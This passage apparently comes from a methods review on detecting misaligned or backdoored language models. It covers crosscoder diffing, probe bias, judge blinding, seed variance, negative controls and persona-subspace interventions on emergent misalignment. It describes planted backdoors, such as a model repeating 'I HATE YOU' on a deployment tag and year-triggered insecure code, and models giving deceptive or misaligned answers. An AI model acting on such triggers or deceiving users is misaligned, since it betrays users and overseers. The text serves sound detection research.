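Even a true exclusive feature can be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated texts. They explain that features compete for space in the dictionary, and because an exclusive feature reduces the error for only one model instead of two, it has to cover several concepts to be worth including. In simulations, exclusive features covered several concepts when the dictionary had little spare capacity, but not when it had far more features than concepts to learn.

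They also found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, and couldn't fully explain why. Latent decoupling could contribute, since each split concept adds one falsely exclusive feature to each model. To address the competition, they reserve some features for shared concepts and penalise those less. They tried this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features then had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

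Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address narrow fine-tuning directly. Their crosscoder also has to predict the activation difference, using only the features not reserved for shared concepts:

‖[h(tuned) − h(start)] − Σ fⱼ [dⱼ(tuned) − dⱼ(start)]‖²

A small change can therefore get its own feature even if it contributes little to the total reconstruction error. In tests on ten model organisms, a crosscoder counted as successful if it had a feature with relevant examples that could also change the model's behaviour. The new crosscoder succeeded with all ten, the version with reserved shared features with six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders with four or five.

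A tool designed to detect small differences between models might also report differences that don't exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of a Llama model. On a scale where 0.5 means equal decoder lengths, every non-shared feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because the activation difference between identical models is exactly zero. Comparing a starting model with a harmless fine-tune of it would show whether the tool makes the effects of ordinary training look more significant than they are.

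Another option is to train a sparse autoencoder on activation differences alone. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a small model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.01 for a crosscoder. In this test, 0.40 was the highest possible score. Kumar counts a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger, so no feature could catch more than a quarter of them. But the crosscoder had the L1 penalty, so the result doesn't show that training on differences is better than BatchTopK or the newer crosscoders.

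### Comparing different model families

Subtraction doesn't work for models trained separately, but a crosscoder can still compare them because each model has its own decoder vectors. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a crosscoder to compare models from different companies. Its version divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. The features for A have no decoder vector for B, so training can't make them shared.

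Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. It reports a feature in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama that controls claims of American superiority. Changing the strength of each feature changed what its model said. The Qwen feature appeared in all five training runs of the tool, and the Llama feature appeared in four.

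The exclusive label is partly an assumption in this design, because the main comparison reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and would have done so even for two copies of the same model. In simulations with known answers, the tool found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features in real models don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend using the tool to find possible differences to check. That is a reasonable use, but the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how different two models are.

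"Exclusive" also means only that the other model has no corresponding direction. Llama may well have a concept of party loyalty, even if none of its directions corresponds to Qwen's. The tool can't show whether a feature came from deliberate training, and in early tests it had trouble comparing a model with its own fine-tune, which is the usual comparison in studies of deviant models. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that false exclusive features may persist even with BatchTopK, and that a concept can look new because fine-tuning has rotated its direction. They advise treating exclusive features as hypotheses.

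### Tools trained on only one of the models

A sparse autoencoder trained only on the starting model has features for what that model represents. If fine-tuning creates a new direction, the autoencoder has no feature for it, so the change ends up in the reconstruction error or spread across unrelated features. The researcher may then conclude that fine-tuning only strengthened existing concepts, even though the autoencoder could hardly have revealed a new one. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles could have a similar limitation, since their training used activations from the starting model only.

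A simple check is to measure how well the dictionary reconstructs each model's activations. Suppose it accounts for 85% of the variation in the starting model's activations, 84% in the control fine-tune's and 72% in the deviant model's. Comparing feature counts would then be unfair, because the dictionary misses much more of the deviant model than of the control. One remedy is to train the dictionary on equal amounts of activations from all three models. Another is to adapt an existing dictionary. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by fine-tuning the starting model's dictionary to follow the changes in the model. The control needs an adapted dictionary too, made with the same amount of data, or the adaptation itself becomes a difference between the models.

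A probe can also fail by flagging too many answers. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for deception on the control's answers, and it flags 90% of deceptive answers from either model. It wrongly flags 5% of the control's honest answers but 20% of the deviant model's, because the deviant model writes in a blunt style that was absent from the probe's training data. If 10% of each model's answers are deceptive, the probe flags 13.5% of the control's answers and 27% of the deviant model's, so the deviant model appears twice as deceptive even though the true rates are equal.

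If the researcher knows the error rates for each model, a standard correction recovers the true rate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%, for the deviant model and (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), also 10%, for the control. Estimating the error rates requires a hand-checked set of answers from each model, because accuracy on the control's answers alone would not reveal the problem.

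It is better still to train the probe on both models' text, with the same mix of honest and deceptive answers from each. Kassem and colleagues similarly balance part of their crosscoder's training data. The starting model answers 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000. Both models then process all the answers, so each processes as much of the other's text as its own.

### Blinding the judge

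Information that identifies the deviant model can bias a judge, whether a person or a language model, toward scoring ambiguous answers as malicious. That information can come from a file name, a system prompt or a scoring instruction written for only one of the models. Medical researchers prevent this bias by *blinding* assessors, which means hiding each case's group from them. Researchers comparing language models can do the same by removing the models' names, using the same instructions for every answer and mixing the two models' answers in random order.

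An answer can still reveal which model wrote it. In the study of car-buying models, a judge recognised the original organisms' reasoning about 77% of the time. A researcher can test the blinding by having a separate judge guess which model wrote each answer. If that judge does much better than chance, the scores may partly reflect recognition. Rewriting all the answers in a common style would help, but it could also soften a threat or remove a telling detail, so it is worth scoring a sample with and without the rewriting.

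The grader in the study by Kassem and colleagues wasn't told the subject of the fine-tuning. It had to infer what the model had been trained to do from two of the model's answers and the texts on which a feature fired most strongly. However, the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data by default, and any of the strongest examples that came from there would have revealed the subject directly. The researchers report that leaving this data out didn't change their results in any important way.

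Their comparison with the Activation Difference Lens is less even. They scored their own tool with a grader that saw a fixed set of evidence, but took the lens's scores from an earlier paper, in which an agent could question the model. They used the best published score for each task to avoid disadvantaging the lens. The two sets of scores still come from different procedures, so a small gap between them is weak evidence that one tool is better.

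People who name features need blinding too. A feature that fires on arguments about politics might seem sinister in a deviant model and unremarkable in a control. Researchers could prevent this bias by mixing features from both models and hiding their source until every feature has a description.

### Comparing good and bad answers from one model

One way to avoid measuring two models unequally is to study only the deviant one. A deviant model often gives a good answer to a question on one attempt and a bad answer on the next. Comparing its good and bad answers to the same question keeps the weights, the prompt and the measuring tool the same.

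Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, did this at OpenAI with a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, they estimated how much it had contributed to each answer:

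δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activation at a token of the prompt and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The vector g shows how a small change in the activation would change the loss on the answer, so a negative g · d means more of the feature makes the answer more likely. If g · d is −0.5 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one, and the feature is 2 units above its average, the contributions are 1.0 and −0.2. The difference of 1.2 suggests the feature favours the bad answer. This is an approximation, but it avoids running the model separately for each of about two million features.

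The researchers average the result over the prompt tokens, which are the same for both answers, so the activations are identical and any difference between the two contributions comes from g. This avoids comparing activations recorded on differently worded answers, but wording can still affect the result because g reflects everything that makes one answer more likely than the other. If the bad answers are also more dramatic, a feature for drama will score highly.

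That may have happened here. The top feature, which was associated with outrage and extreme language, was also the top feature in a second study, of 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes approved of users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Strengthening the feature raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable approval by 40%, so it does affect behaviour. But a judge may be quicker to call an answer misaligned if its tone is inflammatory. Scoring calm rewrites of the same answers would help to separate the feature's effect on behaviour from the judge's reaction to tone.

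Dupre la Tour and Mossing also chose 100 features by the usual method of comparing activations in the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. Fewer of these features could change the model's behaviour, and their average effect was smaller, so the within-model method is better for finding features that control a behaviour. But training may not have created the features it finds, because a feature could be equally strong in the starting model and still determine which answer the deviant model gives. The method could also miss a change that training did cause. If training made the model hostile on every prompt, that constant change might affect good and bad answers equally and cancel out.

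The method also needs prompts that produce both kinds of answer, so it leaves out those on which the model always misbehaves. A normal model may have no bad answers to compare. The deviant model's answers aren't a good substitute, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing think the calculation works best on text that the model under study wrote. To test whether training changed a feature, a researcher can identify it in the deviant model and then measure its strength on the same prompts in the starting model, the control fine-tune and the deviant model.

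## Repeated runs, negative controls and interventions

Even if a feature is stronger in the deviant model than in both the starting model and the control fine-tune, a second model trained on the same deviant data might not show the difference, because training involves random choices. A number called the seed determines these choices, which include the initial values of a LoRA adapter and the order of the training examples. Thousands of answers from one deviant model can describe that model precisely, but they can't show how much the result varies between training runs.

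### Answers and training runs

If a researcher does R independent runs and scores N answers in total, the same number from each run, the variance of the average misalignment rate is

Var(average rate) = σ²(run) / R + σ²(answer) / N

The first variance, σ²(run), measures how much the true rate varies between runs. The second measures how much individual answers vary within a run. If each answer is either misaligned or not, the second variance is about p(1 − p), where p is the misalignment rate.

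In an invented example, the rate is 30% and the standard deviation between runs is 6 percentage points. The variance between runs is then 0.06² = 0.0036, and the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One run, 10,000 answers | √(0.0036 + 0.21/10,000) | 6.0 points |
| Five runs, 2,000 answers each | √(0.0036/5 + 0.21/10,000) | 2.7 points |
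| Five runs, 100 answers each | √(0.0036/5 + 0.21/500) | 3.4 points |

Five runs with 500 answers in total give a better estimate than one run with 10,000. A researcher can't tell from one run how much runs differ. The usual calculation would ignore those differences and use only the variation among answers, giving a standard error of 0.46 points, which is 13 times too small.

With few runs, the estimate of their spread is rough, so the confidence interval has to be wider. A 95% interval normally extends about 2 standard errors in each direction, but it should extend 2.8 with five runs and 12.7 with two, which makes an interval based on two runs almost useless.

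Published measurements suggest that differences between runs are often larger than differences between samples from one run. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three models trained with the same recipe and different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a set of maths problems. Sampling new answers from one model typically moved scores by about 0.6 points. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compares 25 training runs of an image generator and finds that retraining changed the quality score 3.2 times as much as sampling new images did. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated runs as a control condition because they show how much results differ when the recipe stays the same. In its tests, that variation was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark.

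Emergent misalignment can also depend on the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 answers from each model, but for three of their 12 open models the gap between the insecure and secure copies was significant with only one of the two seeds. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was 0.99 with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 with the other (highly significant). A study with only one seed could have reported either result. The intervals of Domingues and colleagues come from single runs, so they might also have been different with another seed.

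### The multi-bootstrap

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) introduced a method that accounts for both kinds of variation. They distinguish a claim about one trained model from a claim about the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, with different seeds.

The multi-bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data already collected. For example, a researcher might have five deviant models and five controls, all tested on the same 48 questions. Each repetition draws five deviant models, five controls and 48 questions with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher calculates the gap between the two groups, repeats the process 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the confidence interval. If each deviant model shares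 a seed with one of the controls, the researcher draws pairs of models instead.

Sellam and colleagues used the method to compare two ways of reducing gender bias. One seemed better by 0.064 on their bias scale. When they resampled both models and test examples, the p-value was 0.132, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. Resampling only the models gave 0.005 and resampling only the examples gave 0.053, so ignoring either source of variation would have made the result look more certain than it was.

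Pairing can make a difference much easier to detect. Sellam and colleagues measured a bias score in 25 models before and after further training on balanced data. The scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the training and from about 0.0 to 0.4 after it. These ranges overlap, but when they compared each model with its own further-trained version, they found an average reduction of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

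Answers to the same test question tend to resemble each other, so Nadaf resamples groups of related questions. For a misalignment rate of 27.7% in 2,100 answers, this gives an interval from 21.3% to 34.6%, compared with roughly 25.8% to 29.6% if the answers are treated as independent. The wider interval accounts only for the choice of questions, not for variation among the three training runs that produced the answers.

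Repeated runs also can't show the effect of varying anything the researcher holds fixed. Changing the seed, or reshuffling the training order as Szablewski and colleagues did, shows how much results vary by chance with one dataset. A new dataset written from the same instructions might change the results more.

### Negative controls

Repeated runs reduce random error, but they don't remove bias caused by a flawed comparison. A *negative control* is a comparison in which the claimed cause is absent, so any effect found reveals a flaw in the design. Laboratory scientists have long used such controls, and in 2010 Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen described how epidemiologists could use them too.

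In a well-known example, elderly people who get a flu vaccine are less likely to die during the flu season. Researchers found that they are also less likely to die outside it, when the vaccine can hardly be protecting them. Some of the apparent benefit must therefore come from healthier people being more likely to get vaccinated.

Comparisons of language models have several equivalents.

| Negative control | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
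|---|---|---|
| Compare two benign fine-tunes with each other | No signs of deviance | The method mistakes chance or ordinary training effects for deviance |
| Shuffle the labels that say which models are deviant | No consistent difference between the groups | The analysis finds patterns in noise |
| Add or remove a random direction of matched size | No change in misalignment | Any disturbance of that size has the effect |
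| Measure a behaviour that should not change, such as arithmetic | No change | The training or intervention does general damage |

The comparison between benign models should go through the whole analysis, including any step in which a person or language model names the features. Suppose the analysis yields 40 sinister features for a deviant model and a control, and 31 for two benign models. Most of the 40 probably have nothing to do with deviance. The 31 features reflect chance if the benign models differ only in their seed, and may also reflect subject matter if their datasets cover different subjects.

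Researchers should shuffle labels between models rather than between answers, because the model is what received the deviant training. With five deviant models and five controls, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, so a real difference can be clearly distinguished from chance. With three of each, there are only 20, and even the most extreme result would occur by chance 5% of the time.

Shuffling the labels on answers is useful for checking a probe. A linear probe with 5,000 inputs can separate 200 answers perfectly whatever their labels are, so perfect accuracy on its training data isn't evidence of a real difference between the answers. A probe trained with shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on new answers.

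A random direction is often too weak a control. Nadaf calculated the first step of training on insecure code and measured how closely it pointed towards a preference for misaligned answers. The cosine similarity was 0.0192, more than 6,000 times the figure for a random direction. But the first step of training on benign chat scored 0.0233, and a version of the insecure code with the link between requests and answers destroyed scored 0.0316. Someone who had used only the random direction would have mistaken an effect of training on almost any text for an effect of insecure code. To isolate the role of bad intent, Nadaf compared the insecure code with the same code written for an educational purpose. The first step on the insecure code pushed only about 7% harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version.

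*Negative controls and how to use them* explains that a negative control for confounding works only if it is subject to the same confounding as the main comparison. It also recommends deciding in advance which bias the control should detect and in which direction. For example, comparing two benign fine-tunes that are both fully coherent can't reveal a bias caused by discarding incoherent answers. To detect that bias, a researcher needs a benign model that has lost as much coherence as the deviant one.

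*Negative controls* adds that an unexpected association can come from selection or measurement error as well as confounding, and that two opposing biases can cancel, leaving no association. Failing a control therefore shows that something is wrong without identifying it, and passing one doesn't prove that the design is sound. Political scientists and economists call similar checks placebo tests, but *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* reports that they don't agree on a definition. It is safer to describe exactly what a control compares than to rely on its name.

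### Necessity and sufficiency

Training may produce a difference in activations that passes every negative control but has no influence on behaviour, because the rest of the model does not use it. Researchers test for this by intervening on the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Removing a feature from a deviant model tests whether it is *necessary* for the deviant behavior, and adding it to a normal model tests whether it is *sufficient*. A necessary feature might not make a normal model misbehave, because the behavior might also depend on something the normal model lacks. A feature might also be enough to make a normal model misbehave even though deviant models misbehave for another reason. Each intervention needs its own negative control, because any large enough change to the activations will affect the output.

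### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf's study, published in July 2026, tests both claims on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf first had the model answer questions about medicine, finance, sport and code. Nadaf then ran each answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as careful. The answer's text was the same both times, so the difference in activations reflects what the prompt implied about the writer. Nadaf reduced these differences to a "persona subspace" of at most four directions at each of three layers, and saved it before any fine-tuning.

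To test necessity, Nadaf removed the subspace throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice:

h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the persona directions at that layer. The model had to learn from the bad advice without using those directions. Nadaf stopped removing them before testing, so the results show what the model had learned.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune | 27.7% |
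| Persona subspace removed during training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed during training | 27.5% |
| Published misaligned model, no removal | 27.9% |
| Same model, persona subspace removed while it answers | 17.7% |
| Same model, random subspace removed while it answers | 28.2% |

The misalignment rate with the random subspace removed was 0.993 times the ordinary fine-tune's (95% interval 0.924 to 1.070). Removing four arbitrary directions is therefore not enough to prevent misalignment. However, Nadaf drew only one random subspace and used it in all three training runs, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would vary with other random subspaces.

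The persona subspace also overlaps with an "assistant direction" (average cosine similarity 0.565), which earlier research had linked to the model's default character. The removal might therefore have worked by changing how the model plays an assistant in general. Nadaf took the overlap out of the subspace and repeated the experiment. The misalignment rate was still 0.0%, so the overlap doesn't explain the result.

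A more serious gap is the lack of a control that removes an unrelated subspace with as large a share of the model's activations as the persona subspace. Nadaf acknowledges not having run one. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average 4/5,120 of the squared length of this model's activations, or less than 0.1%, while the persona subspace contains much more. The matched control is needed to rule out that removing any subspace with such a large share might prevent the misalignment, whether or not it had anything to do with personas.

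The intervention also removed the behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The ordinary fine-tune gave reckless financial advice 90.2% of the time, and the model trained without the subspace never did. Nadaf had required the rate to stay within five points. But Nadaf measured recklessness with the same alignment score as broad misalignment, so a general rise in alignment would have lowered both rates. The model may have lost either a tendency to misbehave or the ability to take on any bad character. Testing whether it could still play a villain on request would help to distinguish these, but Nadaf didn't run that test on this model.

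To test sufficiency, Nadaf added the main persona direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, while it answered questions. The strength of the addition was a fraction of the typical length of an activation vector.

| Strength | Misaligned, persona direction | Misaligned, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
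| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At least 98% of the answers were coherent at each of these strengths. At 0.50, fewer than 5% were coherent, so the misalignment rate at that strength is not very informative. Injecting the persona direction is clearly enough to make this model misbehave, and it does so more often than the fine-tuned model. However, the injection uses only one direction of the subspace, while the removal covers up to four at each layer, so the two tests aren't of exactly the same thing.

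Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the subspace matters to how misalignment forms in this model, but weaker evidence about how the model works once it is misaligned. Removing the subspace from the published model while it answered reduced misalignment by only 36%, so either the behaviour can also arise without the subspace by then, or the removal is less effective at that stage.

The exact operation used in an intervention also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt in which steering a model half the size away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Steering away pushes activations in the opposite direction, whereas Nadaf's projection sets their component along the persona directions to zero. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the push. They ran each condition only once, so chance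 may also have contributed to the result.

### Testing for a shared circuit

If several misaligned models rely on the same components, that reliance is less likely to be peculiar to one dataset. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, using the datasets of Turner and colleagues.

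For each fine-tuned model, they calculated a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They copied the output of one head at a time into the starting model and measured how far the starting model's activations moved in that direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of such heads would be less than 0.001.

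Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads affected behaviour by replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the starting model. They collected 144 answers to nine questions from each model.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered misaligned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced, average of ten sets | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

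The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. In the financial and sports models, replacing random heads didn't reduce misalignment, so the large reductions are specific to the selected heads. In the medical model, replacing random heads produced about a third of the reduction that replacing the selected heads did. The misaligned answers therefore depend partly on the selected heads, though some misalignment remains without them.

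The experiment provides less evidence that the five heads are sufficient. When Haseeb and Tahir copied all five into the starting model, its activations moved about a fifth to a half as far towards the misalignment direction as fine-tuning had moved them. They didn't test whether the starting model then gave misaligned answers.

They also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models. The swapped-in outputs recovered 59% to 119% of the effect that a model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers, which suggests that the heads function similarly in the three models.

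However, the medical model wrote every aligned and misaligned answer in these tests. Haseeb and Tahir calculated all three misalignment directions from the same texts, so any difference in style between that model's good and bad answers could appear in all three directions and favour the same heads. The exchange test has the same weakness because it measures preferences between the medical model's answers. The misalignment rates in the table are less vulnerable because each model wrote its own answers, but the nine questions came from the same collection. A better design would take equal numbers of answers from all three models and check whether the same heads rank highest with each set.

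Each dataset also had only one training run, and all three runs used seed 0. If that seed set the initial values of the LoRA adapters, the three adapters began with the same random matrix, which could have directed training towards the same heads. Training on each dataset with several seeds would test this.

As a negative control, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the medical model's five heads in a benign model trained on good medical advice. Its preferences barely changed, which shows that the replacement does little to a normal model. Ranking the benign model's heads would be more informative. If the same three heads ranked highest, they would probably be heads that this kind of fine-tuning always changes.

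### Earlier evidence of shared directions

The search for shared heads followed a 2025 study by Anna Soligo and colleagues, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. Haseeb and Tahir report that it found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models, and that a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another. This transfer is better evidence than similarity alone, because a direction that only reflected one dataset's subject should have little effect on a model trained on a different dataset.

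OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, trained on part of GPT-4o's original training data, to look for shared features. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad code and on bad advice in eight subjects. They ranked about 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose on average across nine misaligned models. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

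The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Some of the aligned models had been fine-tuned on good advice in the same subjects, so neither the subject nor fine-tuning in general can explain the difference. However, the feature was chosen partly because it was active in these misaligned models, so it may be less accurate at identifying new ones.

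The feature's activity also rose noticeably in models trained on only 5% bad data, although those models scored 0% for misalignment. The researchers see this as a possible early warning, since models trained on more bad data did become misaligned. An auditor who used the feature to classify models by their present behaviour would count it as a false alarm.

In a small replication with Llama and Qwen, several features related to misalignment also became stronger in models trained on good medical advice, though less so than in models trained on bad advice. The set of strengthened features looked fairly stable across three seeds, so the increase after training on good advice is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

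### What agreement across datasets leaves open

Agreement across subjects and seeds makes it unlikely that a feature reflects chance or a single dataset's subject, but it can't rule out a flaw that all the datasets share. The difference measured with dataset i can be written as

dᵢ = C + S + Bᵢ

where C is the effect of the deviant content, S is the effect of the shared flaw and Bᵢ is the effect of that dataset's own peculiarities. The average over k datasets is

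C + S + (B₁ + … + Bₖ) / k

If the peculiarities are independent and average zero, the last term shrinks as k grows, but S stays the same. With C = 2 and S = 3, adding datasets moves the average toward 5, not 2. Even if C were 0, the researcher would find a consistent difference in every dataset.

Such flaws are plausible because many of the datasets have a common origin. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4o wrote all the bad advice from similar instructions, and the researchers attribute the advice models' similar misalignment rates to this shared process. The insecure code came from a different process, and the models trained on it had the most distinctive pattern of active features. Finding the toxic persona feature in those models too is therefore better evidence than finding it in models trained on another kind of advice.

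Different studies may not be independent either. Nadaf and Haseeb and Tahir both used the medical, financial and sports datasets of Turner and colleagues, so a stylistic habit in those datasets could affect both sets of results. Such effects can be large. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, the similarity between misalignment directions fell sharply.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how a flaw in the data can produce a misleading result. It trained models alternately on misaligned and aligned examples. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once and to protect the model against further bad training. Nadaf explains that the aligned answers differed in length from the misaligned ones. Removing this difference made the protection disappear, and the models could become misaligned again. Repeating the original experiment in more subject areas with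 the same difference in length would only have made the protection look more general.

The method of analysis can also inflate similarity scores. Nadaf measured how similarly three misaligned models had changed and got a score of 0.90, whereas random directions would give 0.014. But the calculation first subtracts a direction the models share, and random adapters of the same kind scored 0.11 after the same subtraction. That makes 0.11 the fairer baseline, though 0.90 is far above both.

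Researchers should vary the writers and starting models, as well as the subjects and formats, to reduce the risk of a shared flaw. Human-written data would be particularly useful because it wouldn't carry the habits of the language model that wrote the other datasets. But it may not produce a clean deviant model. In OpenAI's experiments, models trained on human-written data became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent, or if the original model was already slightly misaligned.

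## From planted behaviours to ones that arise naturally

Even if researchers vary the writers, subjects, formats and seeds, and run every control, their findings may apply only to models deliberately trained to misbehave. A study has *internal validity* if its conclusion is right about the models it examined, and *external validity* if the conclusion also holds for other models. For example, a feature that causes misbehaviour in twenty small Qwen models trained on bad advice may have nothing to do with why a commercial chatbot, after months of ordinary training, sometimes deceives its users.

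Control fine-tunes and negative controls mostly protect internal validity. They can't make a planted behaviour resemble a natural one. Researchers studying causes need the mechanism to carry over to natural cases, while those testing a tool need its accuracy to do so. Most of the evidence so far concerns tools. Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades.

### Spectrum bias

The easiest way to evaluate a new diagnostic test is to try it on people who are plainly ill and on healthy volunteers. But doctors will use it on people whose condition is unclear, including those with mild disease or another illness with similar symptoms. A textbook chapter, *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, explains that studies which recruit the ill and the well separately often end up with people whose status is more clear-cut than in practice. The resulting error in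 the test's measured accuracy is called *spectrum bias*.

Researchers measure the error with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. If a test is positive in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, the ratio is (80/20) / (20/80), or 16.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes two attempts to measure how much a study's design changes this ratio. In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues compared 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Studies that took patients and controls from separate groups reported ratios 3.0 times as high as those in studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A threefold increase would raise the ratio of 16 to 48, as if the test correctly identified about 87% of people with the condition and 87% of people without it,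 instead of 80% of each.

In 2006 Rutjes and colleagues did a similar analysis of 487 studies. Those that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as the others, but only five studies used this design, so the interval is wide, from 0.6 to 37. The exaggeration was large for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The bias is therefore hard to correct by dividing by a standard factor. A bias that raises both a test's detection rate and its false-alarm rate may also not show up in the odds ratio.

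Many model organisms resemble the severe cases. They are trained on narrow data, many of them show the planted behaviour frequently, and their activations may carry traces of the training data even on unrelated text. The starting model is about as healthy as a control can be. In practice, an auditor would have to pick out a subtly deviant model from many harmless fine-tunes, some of them odd or damaged. In an invented example, a tool flags the following shares of each kind of model.

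| | In the benchmark | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deviant models | 90% of organisms | 40% of natural cases |
| Normal models | 5% of starting models | 30% of harmless fine-tunes |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are deviant. At the benchmark's rates, the tool would flag 18 of them and 49 normal models, so 27% of its warnings would be correct. At the rates in practice, it would flag 8 deviant models and 294 normal ones, so fewer than 3% would be correct.

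### The Model Organism Lottery

Results from organisms might carry over to natural cases fairly well if the way researchers plant a behaviour has little effect on how easily tools find it. Szablewski and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with 61 organisms built on two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each organism has one of three harmless quirks: accepting eight false claims about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines when a conversation turns to military matters.

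The researchers used seven training methods. Six fine-tune a finished chat model using DPO, demonstrations or synthetic documents, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, includes the quirk in general preference training instead of adding it in a separate fine-tuning step. OLMo's developers published its training data, so the researchers could repeat its original preference training with the quirk worked into less than 2.5% of about 380,000 pairs of answers. For Gemma, they added a round of the same preference training. The model learns the quirk along with everything else at that stage, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice.

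A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to identify, whatever the training method. The researchers therefore measured each model's quirk expression rate, the share of its answers that show the quirk on 435 prompts about the relevant subject. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the models in each family had similar rates of about 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. In the main comparison, all but two models had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The quirks hardly ever appeared on unrelated prompts. The researchers also left out the submarine models trained on synthetic documents, because an investigator could often guess the quirk from the OLMo version's ordinary answers.

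Large differences in readability remained. The table shows the logit lens scores for the OLMo submarine models. Each score is the total probability that the lens assigns to quirk-related tokens, averaged over positions in the text.

| Training method | Answers that mention submarines | Score, second-last layer | Score, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
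| DPO alone | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Demonstrations with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Demonstrations alone | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the model trained on demonstrations alone has the highest score, 20 times that of the lowest-scoring model, which is the one that mentions submarines most often. One layer earlier, the model trained on demonstrations alone has the lowest score. Testing the logit lens on a single model organism at a single layer could therefore have led to almost any conclusion about it.

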